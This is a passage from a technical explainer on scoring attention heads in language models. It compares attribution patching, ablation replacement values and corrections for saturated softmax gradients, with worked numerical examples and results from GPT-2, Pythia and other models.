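The procedure above patches the contrasting output into the clean run, which tests whether the model needs the head's information to give the clean answer. Patching the clean output into the contrasting run instead tests whether that information is enough to restore the clean answer. The two tests can give very different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, patching one of them in the clean run has no effect, but patching one in the contrasting run restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, patching one in the clean run removes the answer, and patching one in the contrasting run has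 no effect.

The gradient has to come from the run that the patch alters. Nanda patched clean outputs into the contrasting run, and so took the gradient on the contrasting prompt, while Kramár and colleagues did the opposite in most of their experiments. The direction of the patch affects the error. Suppose the two runs in the three-dimensional example differ only in this head. The gradient at the contrasting output is $(3, -1, -1)$ and the change back to the clean output is $(2, 0, -1)$, so the estimate is 7, when the true effect is 5. This estimate is too large, whereas the earlier one, for the opposite direction, was too small.

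In this example, averaging the sizes of the two estimates gives exactly 5 because $M$ is quadratic. In a real model, other heads also differ between the runs, so patching in the two directions measures different effects, and the average of the estimates may not match either effect.

A midpoint gradient, taken halfway between the two outputs, also gives 5 here. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that midpoint gradients come close to the true effect when a patch replaces the whole state at the position where the model produces its answer. On sets that contain every prompt pair in both orders, the usual gradient's error is about twice as large and has the opposite sign. Midpoint gradients take a lot of compute for single heads, because each head needs its own forward and backward pass.

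There is little evidence on which patching direction gives better head scores. Kramár and colleagues found that an improved version of the score worked notably worse on the John and Mary task in the largest Pythia model when they patched clean activations into the contrasting run. They had no satisfactory explanation for this.

### Logit difference or log-probability

The logit difference is linear in the model's logits, so it adds no curvature of its own. It is also unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally. However, it depends on the choice of wrong answer, which may be arbitrary if the text has several plausible continuations. For their main results, Kramár and colleagues used the negative log-probability of the clean answer instead, and Zhang and Wang also used the log-probability of the correct token.

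Like the loss, log-probability becomes nearly flat when the model is confident. If "Mary" and "John" were the only options in the three-dimensional example, a logit difference of 3 would give "Mary" a probability $p$ of 0.953. The slope of $\ln p$ with respect to the logit difference is $1 - p$, or 0.047. The estimated effect of the patch is $0.047\times(-3) = -0.14$, while the true change in $\ln p$ is $-2.08$. The estimate is 60% of the true effect for the logit difference but only 7% for the log-probability.

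This matters less for ranking heads. With two possible answers, switching to log-probability multiplies every score on a prompt pair by the same factor, $1 - p$, so their order doesn't change. When Kramár and colleagues compared three metrics on the largest Pythia model, the choice had little effect on how well the scores ranked components. But when scores are averaged over many pairs, log-probability gives less weight to pairs on which the model is confident.

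Nanda advises against using probability as the metric, because a patch that closes half the gap in log-probability may barely change the probability. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* used probability when patching average clean outputs into contrasting prompts. Its first-order scores and exact patches still agreed on 90% of the top 50 heads.

Attribution patching fails when the metric is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice that measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this divergence is zero when nothing has been patched and can never be negative. The unpatched run is therefore at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so every head gets a score of zero.

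Even with a good metric, a high score can be ambiguous. A patch can raise "Paris" relative to "Rome" by adding information about the Eiffel Tower or just by disrupting the model's recognition of the Colosseum. Nanda suspects that patches at some tokens of the building's name have the first effect and patches at other tokens have the second.

### Nanda's experiments and later tests

Nanda compared attribution patching with exact activation patching on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and they broadly recovered the set of heads that earlier research had identified. For whole layers, the estimates were good for attention outputs and most feed-forward outputs, but poor for the first feed-forward layer and the residual stream.

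Backup heads were an exception. These heads change their attention when another head fails, but over the full step from one prompt to the other, the changes largely cancel. The gradient reflects only the start of that step, so a backup head can get a large score even if its true effect is small. Nanda considered this useful in an exploratory method, since it flags heads that would otherwise be easy to miss.

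Nanda's main explanation for the poor results on the residual stream was layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each layer. Roughly, it divides the vector by its length. Suppose a patch replaces the vector $(1, 0)$ with $(0, 1)$. Both have length 1, so the correct result after rescaling is $(0, 1)$. The first-order estimate is $(1, 1)$, because the derivative ignores changes along the vector's original direction and so does not remove the old content. For a small patch from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.1)$, the estimate is $(1, 0.1)$ and the correct result is $(0.995, 0.0995)$. Patching a single head usually makes a small change like this.

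Later evidence casts doubt on this explanation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 models to work with a fixed rescaling factor, which makes the step linear, but attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate.

The difference between large and small components has held up better, though with exceptions. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of patching on 100 prompt pairs in eight models. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and exact effects. The attention column is for the combined output of all heads in a layer.

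| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.671 | 0.961 | 0.551 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.728 | 0.981 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.684 | 0.933 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |

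The correlation for attention outputs is about 0.88 or higher in six models, but below 0.5 in GPT-2 large and Qwen2-7B. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Gemma2-2B is larger than GPT-2 large and has a correlation of 0.942.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried a modified backward pass that treats the rescaling factors and part of each activation function as constants. For attention outputs, this raised the correlation to 0.965 in GPT-2 large but only to 0.569 in Qwen2-7B. Baroni and colleagues found that making the rescaling linear did not help much, so the activation functions in the feed-forward layers may cause much of the error.

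*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a similar contrast between two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, attribution patching of whole layers had a correlation of 0.946 with exact patching. In π0.5, it predicted a large positive effect for changes to direction words in the instructions, but the true effect was negative.

Kramár and colleagues ran the largest systematic test of attribution patching on single heads, using Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any other existing method they tried. But many of the components it missed were queries and keys, for which Nanda had reported good results. The test compared rankings, not effect sizes, so it does not show how accurate an individual score is.

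### Scoring a connection between two heads

The same product can estimate how much one head affects the output through another. Suppose head $b$ is in a later layer than head $a$, and imagine that $b$ reads its own copy $x^{(b)}$ of the residual stream. The score for the connection is the change in $a$'s output times the gradient with respect to that copy:

$$\hat\Delta_{a\to b} = \sum_i \left(z'_{a,i} - z_{a,i}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial x^{(b)}_i}.$$

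The gradient is the sum of three parts, one each for $b$'s query, key and value. The query part, for instance, is $W_Q^{\top}\,\partial M/\partial q_i$ divided by the rescaling factor, which Nanda treats as a constant. Scoring the parts separately shows whether $a$ affects where $b$ attends or what $b$ passes on. In GPT-2 small this gives 28,512 connections between heads, all scored using the same two forward passes and one backward pass.

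On the John and Mary task, Nanda's scores showed that a head in the middle of the model received information about the repeated name through its values and affected later, name-copying heads through their queries. Syed and colleagues extended the method to feed-forward layers and kept the connections with the largest absolute scores. On two of three tasks, the result was closer to the circuits researchers had worked out by hand than the result of an earlier method based on exact patching. The individual scores, however, were only loosely related to the exact effects.

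## Choosing what replaces the head: zero, mean or another prompt's output

Attribution patching explicitly uses the head's output on the contrasting prompt as the replacement value. The gate gradient implicitly uses zero, because moving the gate from 1 to 0 moves the head's output to zero. The same heads can rank very differently under a different replacement value.

### One formula, four replacement values

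If $c$ is the value that replaces a head's output $z$, the first-order estimate has the same form as in attribution patching:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(z)\cdot(c - z).$$

| Replacement | Value of $c$ | Computation beyond one forward and one backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | None |
| Dataset mean | $\bar z$, the head's average output over a set of texts | One forward pass over the set |
| Resampled output | The head's output on a random other text | None, if the texts in a batch swap their stored outputs |
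| Contrasting prompt | The head's output on a prompt that differs in one detail | One forward pass per prompt |

The gradient comes from the unmodified run in every row, so a single backward pass per text is enough for all four scores.

A gate can also represent any of these choices. If the head adds $g z + (1-g)c$ to the residual stream, a gate of 1 gives the normal model and a gate of 0 gives the replacement. The derivative of $M$ with respect to $g$ at $g=1$ is $\nabla M\cdot(z-c)$, which is minus the estimate above. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (Evci, 2018) used the mean version to choose which units to prune from small image networks, because replacing a unit's output with zero "fails for units that generate constant values".

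Replacing the head's output with the dataset mean or with resampled outputs gives almost the same result to first order. The estimate is linear in $c$, so averaging it over many resampled outputs gives exactly the estimate for the dataset mean. Taking the absolute value for each resampled output before averaging gives a score at least as large as the one from the mean. Exact ablations with the mean and with resampled outputs can differ much more, because the actual metric is nonlinear in $c$.

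Absolute values are still needed when the mean replaces the head's output. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gate gradient is zero. If the attention layer has a trainable output bias (a fixed vector that it adds at every position), the average gradient with respect to that bias is zero too. Together, these imply that the signed scores average to zero over the training data for any fixed vector $c$ that is the same at every position.

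### An example in which the order reverses

Suppose a metric has a slope of 1 with respect to the output of each of two heads, whatever those outputs are. Head A outputs 5 on every text. Head B outputs +1 on half of the texts and −1 on the other half. The table gives each head's average absolute score.

| Replacement | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 1 |
| Dataset mean | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled output | 0 | 1 |
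| Contrasting prompt that flips B's output | 0 | 2 |

A is five times as important as B when the replacement is zero, but has no importance with any of the other replacements. Because the slope is constant, the estimates exactly match what real ablations would give. The reversal therefore comes from the choice of replacement, not from error in the linear approximation.

A head's output on any text is its average output plus a deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The four replacement values therefore measure different things:

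- Zero measures the effect of deleting the head's term from the residual stream, including anything it adds on every text.
- The mean measures how much the metric depends on differences in the head's output between texts. A head that always adds the same vector scores zero, even if deleting that vector would ruin the model.
- A resampled output measures the effect of supplying information from the wrong text.
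- A contrasting prompt measures the head's part in handling the one detail that differs between the prompts.

The mean also depends on which texts go into it. Suppose a head adds a fixed vector whenever the text is Python code. Its mean output over Python files is that same vector, so the head scores zero. Its mean over general text is different, so the head can score highly on Python. A researcher who wants to know how a model chooses a variable name may prefer the Python mean, because it leaves out heads that only identify the programming language.

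The average must also account for token position. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computed a separate mean for each position, but pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Without this pooling, the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would come from that prompt alone and would restore the information the ablation was meant to remove. For zero ablation, they left the head's output unchanged at the padding token before the text. That token is the same for every prompt, and heads may attend to it when no other token stands out.

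### Folding a constant output into a bias

A constant output like head A's does not need a head to produce it. The output of an attention layer at position $i$ is the sum of its heads' outputs plus the output bias, $\sum_h z_{h,i} + b_O$. If one head always adds the vector $c$, an engineer can delete the head and change the bias to

$$b_O' = b_O + c.$$

The model then computes the same function with one head fewer. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves this for any unit that feeds into a linear step. If a unit is held at a constant $c$, adding $c$ times its outgoing weights to the next bias reproduces its contribution exactly. For several such units, the total correction is the sum of the individual ones.

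GPT-2's heads have a constant part of this kind. The model adds a fixed vector $b_V$ to every value vector, which the first section's description of a head left out. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, averaging the values leaves $b_V$ unchanged, and the head adds $W_O b_V$ at every position regardless of where it attends. Moving $W_O b_V$ into the output bias would leave the model's predictions unchanged, but it would change the head's zero-ablation effect and its gate gradient, because zeroing the head would no longer remove that vector. The mean-replacement score would stay the same, since the head's output and its mean would shift by the same amount.

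Asiaee argues that two networks computing the same function should get the same pruning decisions. Zero replacement fails this requirement because moving a constant from a head's output into a bias can change the head's score without changing the function. Asiaee tested a different change, multiplying a unit's output by a factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. When units were ranked by the variance of their outputs, the sets kept in the equivalent networks overlapped hardly more than random sets would. This rescaling doesn't affect first-order scores with any of the four replacements, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the output grows.

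### Which value matches deleting a head

If an engineer deletes a head and changes nothing else, zero is the correct replacement value. Michel and colleagues removed heads from BERT this way when they measured its speed, so the gate gradient estimated the effect of that removal. If the engineer also adds the head's average output to the layer's bias, the mean is the correct value. An attention layer without a bias needs one extra vector to hold it. An ordinary bias is the same at every position, so it cannot hold a separate mean for each position. It also cannot hold a resampled output or the output on a contrasting prompt, because these change with the text. They are useful for studying a model but are a poor match for a pruned one.

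In the reversal example, the better head to remove depends on the kind of deletion. Under plain deletion it is B, because losing A shifts the metric by 5. If the mean is folded into the bias, removing A leaves the metric unchanged, while removing B still shifts it by 1 on every text, so A is the better choice. Someone who ranks heads by gate gradient and then folds in their means would wrongly remove B.

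Folding the mean output into a later bias is well established for other parts of a network. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) removes feed-forward neurons whose outputs vary little and adds their mean contribution to the bias of the next linear layer, which reduces the need for retraining. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that this kind of compensation can largely replace retraining in pruned language models. Evci combined the same correction with the first-order mean score while training a network to recognise handwritten digits. The network shrank from 20,522 to 4,019 parameters and still reached 98.42% accuracy.

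The mean isn't always the best constant. Evci also tested networks with the tanh function, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. Replacing units with their means raised the loss up to seven times as much as it did in a similar network with ReLU. Evci suggests that a unit usually at one extreme or the other should perhaps not be replaced with a value in the middle.

Choosing a better constant takes curvature as well as gradients. For a single number $z_s$ on text $s$, with slope $g_s$ and second derivative $h_s$ of the loss, Asiaee minimises the second-order estimate of the average loss and obtains

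$$c^\star = \frac{\sum_s h_s z_s - \sum_s g_s}{\sum_s h_s},$$

provided the sum of the $h_s$ is positive. If the slopes sum to zero and the curvature is the same on every text, $c^\star$ is the mean. First-order information cannot identify a best constant, because a linear estimate of the loss either keeps falling in some direction or does not depend on $c$ at all.

### The costs of a distant replacement

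A replacement value far from the head's usual outputs stretches the linear estimate further. The later section on curvature covers the size of this error, but a comparison of distances already shows which choices are riskier. Let $V$ be the average squared distance between a head's output and its mean. The average squared distance to the replacement value is then

- $V + |\bar z|^2$ for zero,
- $V$ for the mean, and
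- $2V$ for a resampled output.

The mean is closer on average to the head's original output than any other constant. Zero is farther from it on average than a resampled output if the squared length of the head's mean output exceeds $V$, as it does for head A. A contrasting prompt that shares most of its tokens with the original usually changes a head's output less than a random text would.

The S-shaped function from the first section shows how much the distance can affect the estimate. Suppose the head's actual output is 4 and its mean output is 3. The gradient is the same whether zero or the mean replaces the head, but with zero the predicted drop is only 15% of the true drop. With the mean, the predicted drop is 0.018 and the true drop is 0.029, so the prediction is 60% of the true drop.

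The second problem also affects exact ablations. The later layers were trained only on activations that the model normally produces, so an unusual replacement may cause damage that has little to do with the information the head carried. Zero may be far outside a head's normal range, and the head may never output even its mean. Head B, for example, has a mean of 0 but outputs only +1 and −1. Kramár and colleagues defined the effects they measured in terms of outputs from real prompts, so their definition excludes both zero and mean ablation.

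A real output from another prompt can still conflict with everything else in the model. Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component can do harm: deletion, which removes information about the current text, and "spoofing", which inserts misleading information. The misleading information either makes the model treat the text as a different one or contradicts what other components contain.

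They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappears, the sensible prediction is 50% for each label, which gives a loss of 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the correct information, but the second also adds false information.

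### Exact ablations disagree with each other

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation to isolate the effect of deletion. It replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, which they find by gradient descent starting from the mean. By definition, no replacement that is independent of the text can do less damage on average.

They compared optimal ablation with other replacements on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers separately. They measured the effect of each ablation as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after it. For the contrasting prompt, they replaced the names with other random names. The last column gives the effect of optimal ablation as a share of each method's effect, for the median component.

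| Replacement | Average effect | Rank correlation with contrasting prompt | Optimal effect as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Dataset mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled output | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Contrasting prompt | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

Zero ablation had about 17 times the average effect of optimal ablation, and its ranking agreed least with the ranking from the contrasting prompt. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the measured effect under the older methods. These measurements used no gradients, so the disagreement cannot come from a linear approximation. Random variation between samples is also unlikely to explain a gap this large. In Huang's copying experiment on the same model, the zero-ablation rankings of all 144 heads on two separate sets of examples had a rank correlation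 of 0.974. A ranking can therefore be highly repeatable and still depend on the choice of zero as the replacement.

Optimal ablation can underestimate a head's importance because its constant is fitted to the task and can supply whatever the task's prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word is a name. A head that provides only that fact would seem unimportant. The small effects measured with optimal ablation also do not predict what happens when an engineer deletes a head without adding the fitted constant to a bias.

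The choice of replacement can even affect whether a known circuit, a set of components and connections identified as responsible for a behaviour, looks good or poor. Li and Janson searched for circuits no larger than the one earlier researchers had worked out by hand for the John and Mary task, ablating everything outside the circuit. The best circuits they found had 84–85% less loss than the hand-made one under the other ablation methods, but only 29% less under optimal ablation.

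Zero and mean ablation can also identify different heads as important. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, one internal feature becomes active at the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing head 3 in layer 12 reduces the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing that head's output with its mean increases the activity by 7%. Zeroing head 2 has almost no effect, but mean-ablating it increases the activity by 14%. The methods sometimes agree. Ablating head 6 with either one reduces the activity of another feature in the same layer by about 30%. These figures cover a single layer of one model, so they are weak evidence of how common such conflicts are.

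Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared zero, mean and resampled values for individual neurons inside attention heads, along with a fourth method they call peak ablation. The method that did the least damage varied between models and experimental conditions.

### Testing a score against the matching ablation

A test of a first-order score has to use the same replacement value as the score. In the reversal example, gate gradients predict the effects of zero ablation perfectly. If a researcher compared them with the effects of mean ablation, they would seem to rank the two heads in the wrong order. The researcher might then blame the gradient for a difference between the exact effects of zero and mean ablation.

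Li and Janson's results show how large this mistake could be in a real model. Across the components of GPT-2 small, the effects of zero ablation and of patching from a contrasting prompt had a rank correlation of 0.590, so even a perfect estimate of the zero-ablation effects would have a rank correlation of only 0.590 with the patching effects. But their measurements cannot directly test gradient scores, because they are based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives every head a first-order score of zero.

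The details of the replacement must also match. A score that uses the mean over general text should be compared with an ablation that uses the same mean at the same positions. For resampled outputs, the estimate and the ablation should use the same pairs of texts. If a gate-gradient score matches zero ablation but not mean ablation, the linear estimate has worked, and it remains to decide which ablation fits the purpose.

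## Saturated attention: large effects with near-zero gradients

A head with a large effect can have a score close to zero even when the score uses the same replacement value as the ablation. One cause is saturation, where a function is nearly flat at its current input, so its gradient is close to zero even though a large change in the input would change its output. Every attention head contains a softmax, which saturates when one token gets nearly all of the attention.

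### A softmax with two tokens

Let $s_{ij}$ be the attention score of position $j$ at position $i$, the scaled dot product of query and key that goes into the softmax. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, "Mary" and "John", and the score for "Mary" is 8 higher. The weight on "Mary" is then $A = 1/(1+e^{-8}) \approx 0.9997$, and its slope with respect to the score gap is $A(1-A) \approx 0.0003$.

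Now suppose a patch replaces the head's query and the gap falls from 8 to −2. The weight on "Mary" drops to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The linear estimate is $-10\times0.0003 = -0.003$, less than 1/250 of the true change. Adding the second-order term only brings it to −0.02, because the curvature at a gap of 8 is also close to zero.

The estimate depends heavily on where the gradient comes from:

| Gap at which the slope is taken | Weight on "Mary" | Slope | Estimated size of the change | True size |
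|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (clean prompt) | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.88 |
| 3 (midpoint) | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| −2 (after the patch) | 0.119 | 0.105 | 1.05 | 0.88 |

Patching in the opposite direction would therefore give an estimate about 20% too large instead of one near zero. Reversing the patch doesn't always help, though, because the curve can be equally flat at both ends, as it is when the gap goes from 8 to −8.

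The same problem affects tokens that get almost no attention. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a token with a small weight $\alpha$ gets a large one only after its score has risen by about $\ln(1/\alpha)$. For "John", whose weight is 0.0003, the rise is about 8. The gradient on the clean prompt barely reflects that a large enough rise would make "John" the main source of information.

The two-token case also applies to longer texts when a patch changes only one token's key. Kramár and colleagues point out that the weight on that token is then an S-shaped function of its own score, however many other tokens there are.

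### The gradient of an attention score

To see the effect on the metric, let $g_{ij} = \partial M/\partial A_{ij}$ be the derivative with respect to an attention weight. It measures how useful the value vector from position $j$ is to the metric. The chain rule gives the derivative with respect to the score:

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\left(g_{ij} - \bar g_i\right), \qquad \bar g_i = \sum_k A_{ik}\,g_{ik}.$$

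*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) derives the same expression in terms of value vectors, as the attention weight times the difference between a token's value and the head's average output, measured along the direction of interest. The first factor is small when the token's weight is near 0, and the second is small when the weight is near 1, because the average is then almost equal to the token's own value.

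A query affects all the scores in its row. *Echo* (2026) gives the derivative of the head's output with respect to the query as $V^{\top} S K/\sqrt{d}$. The rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values, $d$ is the key length, and $A$ is the vector of attention weights for the row. The matrix $S = \mathrm{diag}(A) - AA^{\top}$ contains the variances and covariances that the softmax produces. When one weight is close to 1, every entry of $S$ is close to zero, so the gradient is also close to zero for any keys and values of ordinary size.

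### Gate gradients and softmaxes in later heads

A head's gate gradient equals $\sum_i \bar g_i$ and contains no derivative of the head's own softmax, so saturation of that softmax does not shrink it. Suppose a value from "Mary" adds 2 to the logit difference and a value from "John" subtracts 2. With 0.9997 of the attention on "Mary", the gate gradient is 2.00, and removing the head does lower the logit difference by that amount. Changing the query so that the pre-softmax score for "Mary" falls to 2 below the score for "John" lowers the logit difference by 3.52, but the first-order estimate of that change is only −0.013.

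Gate gradients can underestimate the importance of a head whose effect passes through a later head's saturated attention. Suppose an earlier head supplies information that a later head's query uses, and this adds 10 to the later head's score gap. Removing the earlier head moves the gap from 8 to −2 and lowers the logit difference by 3.52. Its gate gradient is only 0.013, because the backward pass goes through the later head's saturated softmax. A pruning method based on these gradients would remove this head early.

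The John and Mary task has connections of this type because heads in the middle of GPT-2 small influence the name-copying heads by changing their queries. Zhang and Wang also trace most of the error in attribution patching to nonlinear steps after the patched component rather than to curvature at the component itself.

Such connections may carry only a modest share of the total effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports patching experiments on six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters, with the attention weights in later layers held at their original values. Patching the whole residual stream at one position still had 90% of its usual effect, summed over all the layers and positions tested. Because this figure is a total over large patches, some individual heads could still act almost entirely by redirecting later attention.

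### A flat loss on confident predictions

Gate gradients can also vanish at the model's output, because the loss is nearly flat when the model assigns the correct answer a probability near 1.

Within one prompt pair, this mostly rescales the scores, as the comparison of logit difference and log-probability showed. It is a more serious problem for pruning, because different heads may matter on different texts. In a model with a two-word vocabulary, for example, one head might add 10 to the logit difference on texts where the model is right by a margin of 8, while another adds 0.1 on texts where the model is undecided.

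| Head | Size of gate gradient | True rise in loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10, on confident predictions | 0.003 | 2.13 |
| Adds 0.1, on undecided predictions | 0.05 | 0.051 |

The gate gradient makes the second head look about 15 times as important as the first, although removing the first does about 40 times as much damage. Using the logit difference as the metric avoids this error, but ordinary text has no single wrong answer to compare with the correct one.

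In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) recorded saturation in a real model. They took one connection between two components on the John and Mary task and moved its activation in a straight line from one prompt's value to the other's. The gradient of the loss stayed near zero over the first and last fifths of the line and varied noticeably only in between, although the two activations were far apart. A first-order estimate from either end would have missed this connection. The gradient depends on everything between the connection and the output, so the measurement doesn't identify which function was flat, and one connection is little evidence of how common the problem is.

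### Recomputing the attention weights

Kramár and colleagues correct the scores of queries and keys by running the softmax again instead of approximating it. Their method keeps the linear approximation only for what happens after the attention weights. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store every head's queries and keys.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the queries, keys and attention weights, and run backward to get $\partial M/\partial A_{ij}$.
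3. For each query, compute the attention weights that the contrasting query would produce with the clean keys. For each key, compute the weights that would result from replacing that key alone.
4. Multiply each change in attention weight by the derivative from step 2 and add up the products.

For the query at position $i$, with recomputed weights $A'_{ij}$, the corrected score is

$$\hat\Delta^{Q}_i = \sum_j \left(A'_{ij} - A_{ij}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{ij}}.$$

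A key can affect the attention of its own position and every later one. If $A^{(t)}_{ij}$ are the weights after replacing only the key at position $t$, the corrected score for that key is

$$\hat\Delta^{K}_t = \sum_{i\ge t}\sum_j \left(A^{(t)}_{ij} - A_{ij}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{ij}}.$$

Computed directly, the key formula is expensive. A text of $T$ tokens has $T$ keys, each affecting up to $T$ queries, and every query needs a new softmax over up to $T$ positions, so the work grows with $T^3$. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$ by using the fact that changing one score scales all the other weights in its row by the same factor. The inner sum then simplifies to

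$$\frac{A^{(t)}_{it} - A_{it}}{1 - A_{it}}\left(g_{it} - \bar g_i\right).$$

The only new quantity is $A^{(t)}_{it}$. To compute it, the program adds the change in score to $\ln\big(A_{it}/(1-A_{it})\big)$ and applies the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ to the sum. The queries and keys together add less computation than two forward passes to ordinary attribution patching.

The ordinary first-order score has the same second factor, but its first factor is $A_{it}\,\Delta s_{it}$, where $\Delta s_{it}$ is the change in attention score. In the two-token example, suppose a new key for "Mary" lowers its attention score by 10. The second factor is 0.00134, so the ordinary first factor of −10.0 gives a first-order score of −0.013. The corrected first factor is about −2,625, which gives the true effect of −3.52.

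The correction is exact in this example because the metric is linear in the head's output. In a full model, a patched query can affect later heads, and the correction still uses a linear approximation for their softmaxes. It also leaves the scores of head outputs unchanged, so it does not correct the gate gradient of an earlier head that acts through a later head's query.

Kramár and colleagues describe an extension that scores each connection between two components, such as the one from an earlier head's output to a later head's query, and recomputes the later head's softmax for that connection. For connections into feed-forward neurons, they propose a similar correction that estimates the change in a neuron's input linearly and then applies the activation function exactly.

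### The effect on false negatives in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested the correction and ordinary attribution patching on the same Pythia models. They counted each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as a separate component.

One of their prompt pairs was about which country a city is in, with Barcelona in the clean prompt and Beijing in the contrasting one. They also used a version of the John and Mary sentence and a set of 120 pairs made by rearranging six names.

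To compare methods, they ran exact patching on components in descending order of estimated effect and counted the forward passes needed to find the $K$ components with the largest true effects. A perfect ranking takes $K$ passes, but a single false negative near the bottom of the ranking can mean patching almost every component.

On the city prompts, ordinary attribution patching of Pythia-12B ranked many queries and keys low despite their large true effects. Patching many of these components changed some attention weight substantially, as expected if saturation is the cause. Recomputing the softmax removed most of these false negatives. The full method also adds GradDrop, a remedy for cancelling terms that the next section explains, but on these prompts most of the improvement came from the softmax correction.

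Kramár and colleagues recommend the query and key correction without GradDrop when averaging over many prompt pairs. For feed-forward neurons, they recommend ordinary attribution patching. They score a neuron's activation after its nonlinear function, so the gradient doesn't pass through that function, just as a gate gradient doesn't pass through the head's own softmax.

### Attention self-repair

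A score gradient can also vanish when attention is spread over several tokens. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. If two tokens carry similar information, lowering the score of one moves attention to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. This happens inside a single head, unlike the compensation from backup heads.

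For one query position, drop the index $i$. Raising the score $s_j$ raises the weight $A_j$ at a rate of $A_j(1-A_j)$ and lowers every other weight $A_k$ at a rate of $A_jA_k$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = A_j\Big[(1-A_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k\ne j}A_k\,g_k\Big].$$

The weights sum to one, so $1-A_j = \sum_{k\neq j}A_k$. Substituting this gives a sum over pairs of tokens:

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = A_j\sum_{k\ne j}A_k\left(g_j - g_k\right).$$

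This equals the earlier formula with $\bar g$. The pairwise form shows that another token contributes to the gradient only if it receives some attention and its value affects the metric differently.

Edin and colleagues illustrate this with attention weights of $[0.5, 0.5, 0]$ and values of $[1, 1, 0]$. The metric is the head's output, which is 1. The gradient with respect to each of the first two tokens' scores is $0.5\times0.5\times(1-1) = 0$. Removing either token's score moves all the attention to the other and leaves the output at 1. Removing both scores moves the attention to the third token and lowers the output to 0.

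The weight outside the matching tokens determines how complete the repair is. Suppose the weights are $[0.4, 0.4, 0.2]$ and the values are unchanged, so the output is 0.8. Removing the first score changes the weights to $[0, 0.67, 0.33]$ and lowers the output by 0.13. Removing the first two together lowers it by 0.8, three times the sum of their separate effects.

Self-repair does not distort the head's own gate gradient. In the example with weights of $[0.5, 0.5, 0]$, the gate gradient is $0.5\times1 + 0.5\times1 = 1$, which equals the effect of removing the head. As with an ordinary saturated softmax, gradients can underestimate the importance of earlier heads that influence these scores through the queries and keys.

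To look for self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues selected sets of attention weights that included at least one of the most important 1% of weights, ranked by $A_jg_j$. They counted a set as a case if at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and the standard deviation of $g$ across these tokens was less than 10% of its mean. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The count depends on these thresholds, which they chose to get a manageable number of examples.

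### Raising the temperature in the backward pass

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass unchanged but computes gradients as if the attention were more evenly spread. In the backward pass, it divides every attention score by a temperature of 2, recomputes the softmax weights, and uses these flatter weights in the softmax derivative. Tokens with little attention gain weight, so the pairwise sum includes more tokens whose values differ from those of the most attended tokens.

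Suppose the third token in the example has a score 8 below the other two, so its weight is 0.00017 instead of exactly zero. The ordinary gradient for the first token's score is 0.00008. At a temperature of 2, the third token's weight rises to 0.009 and the pairwise formula gives 0.0045, about 54 times the ordinary gradient.

The higher temperature also partly helps with two-token saturation. It reduces a gap of 8 to 4, where the slope is 0.018, so the estimate for changing the gap from 8 to −2 rises from 0.003 to 0.18, compared with a true change of 0.88.

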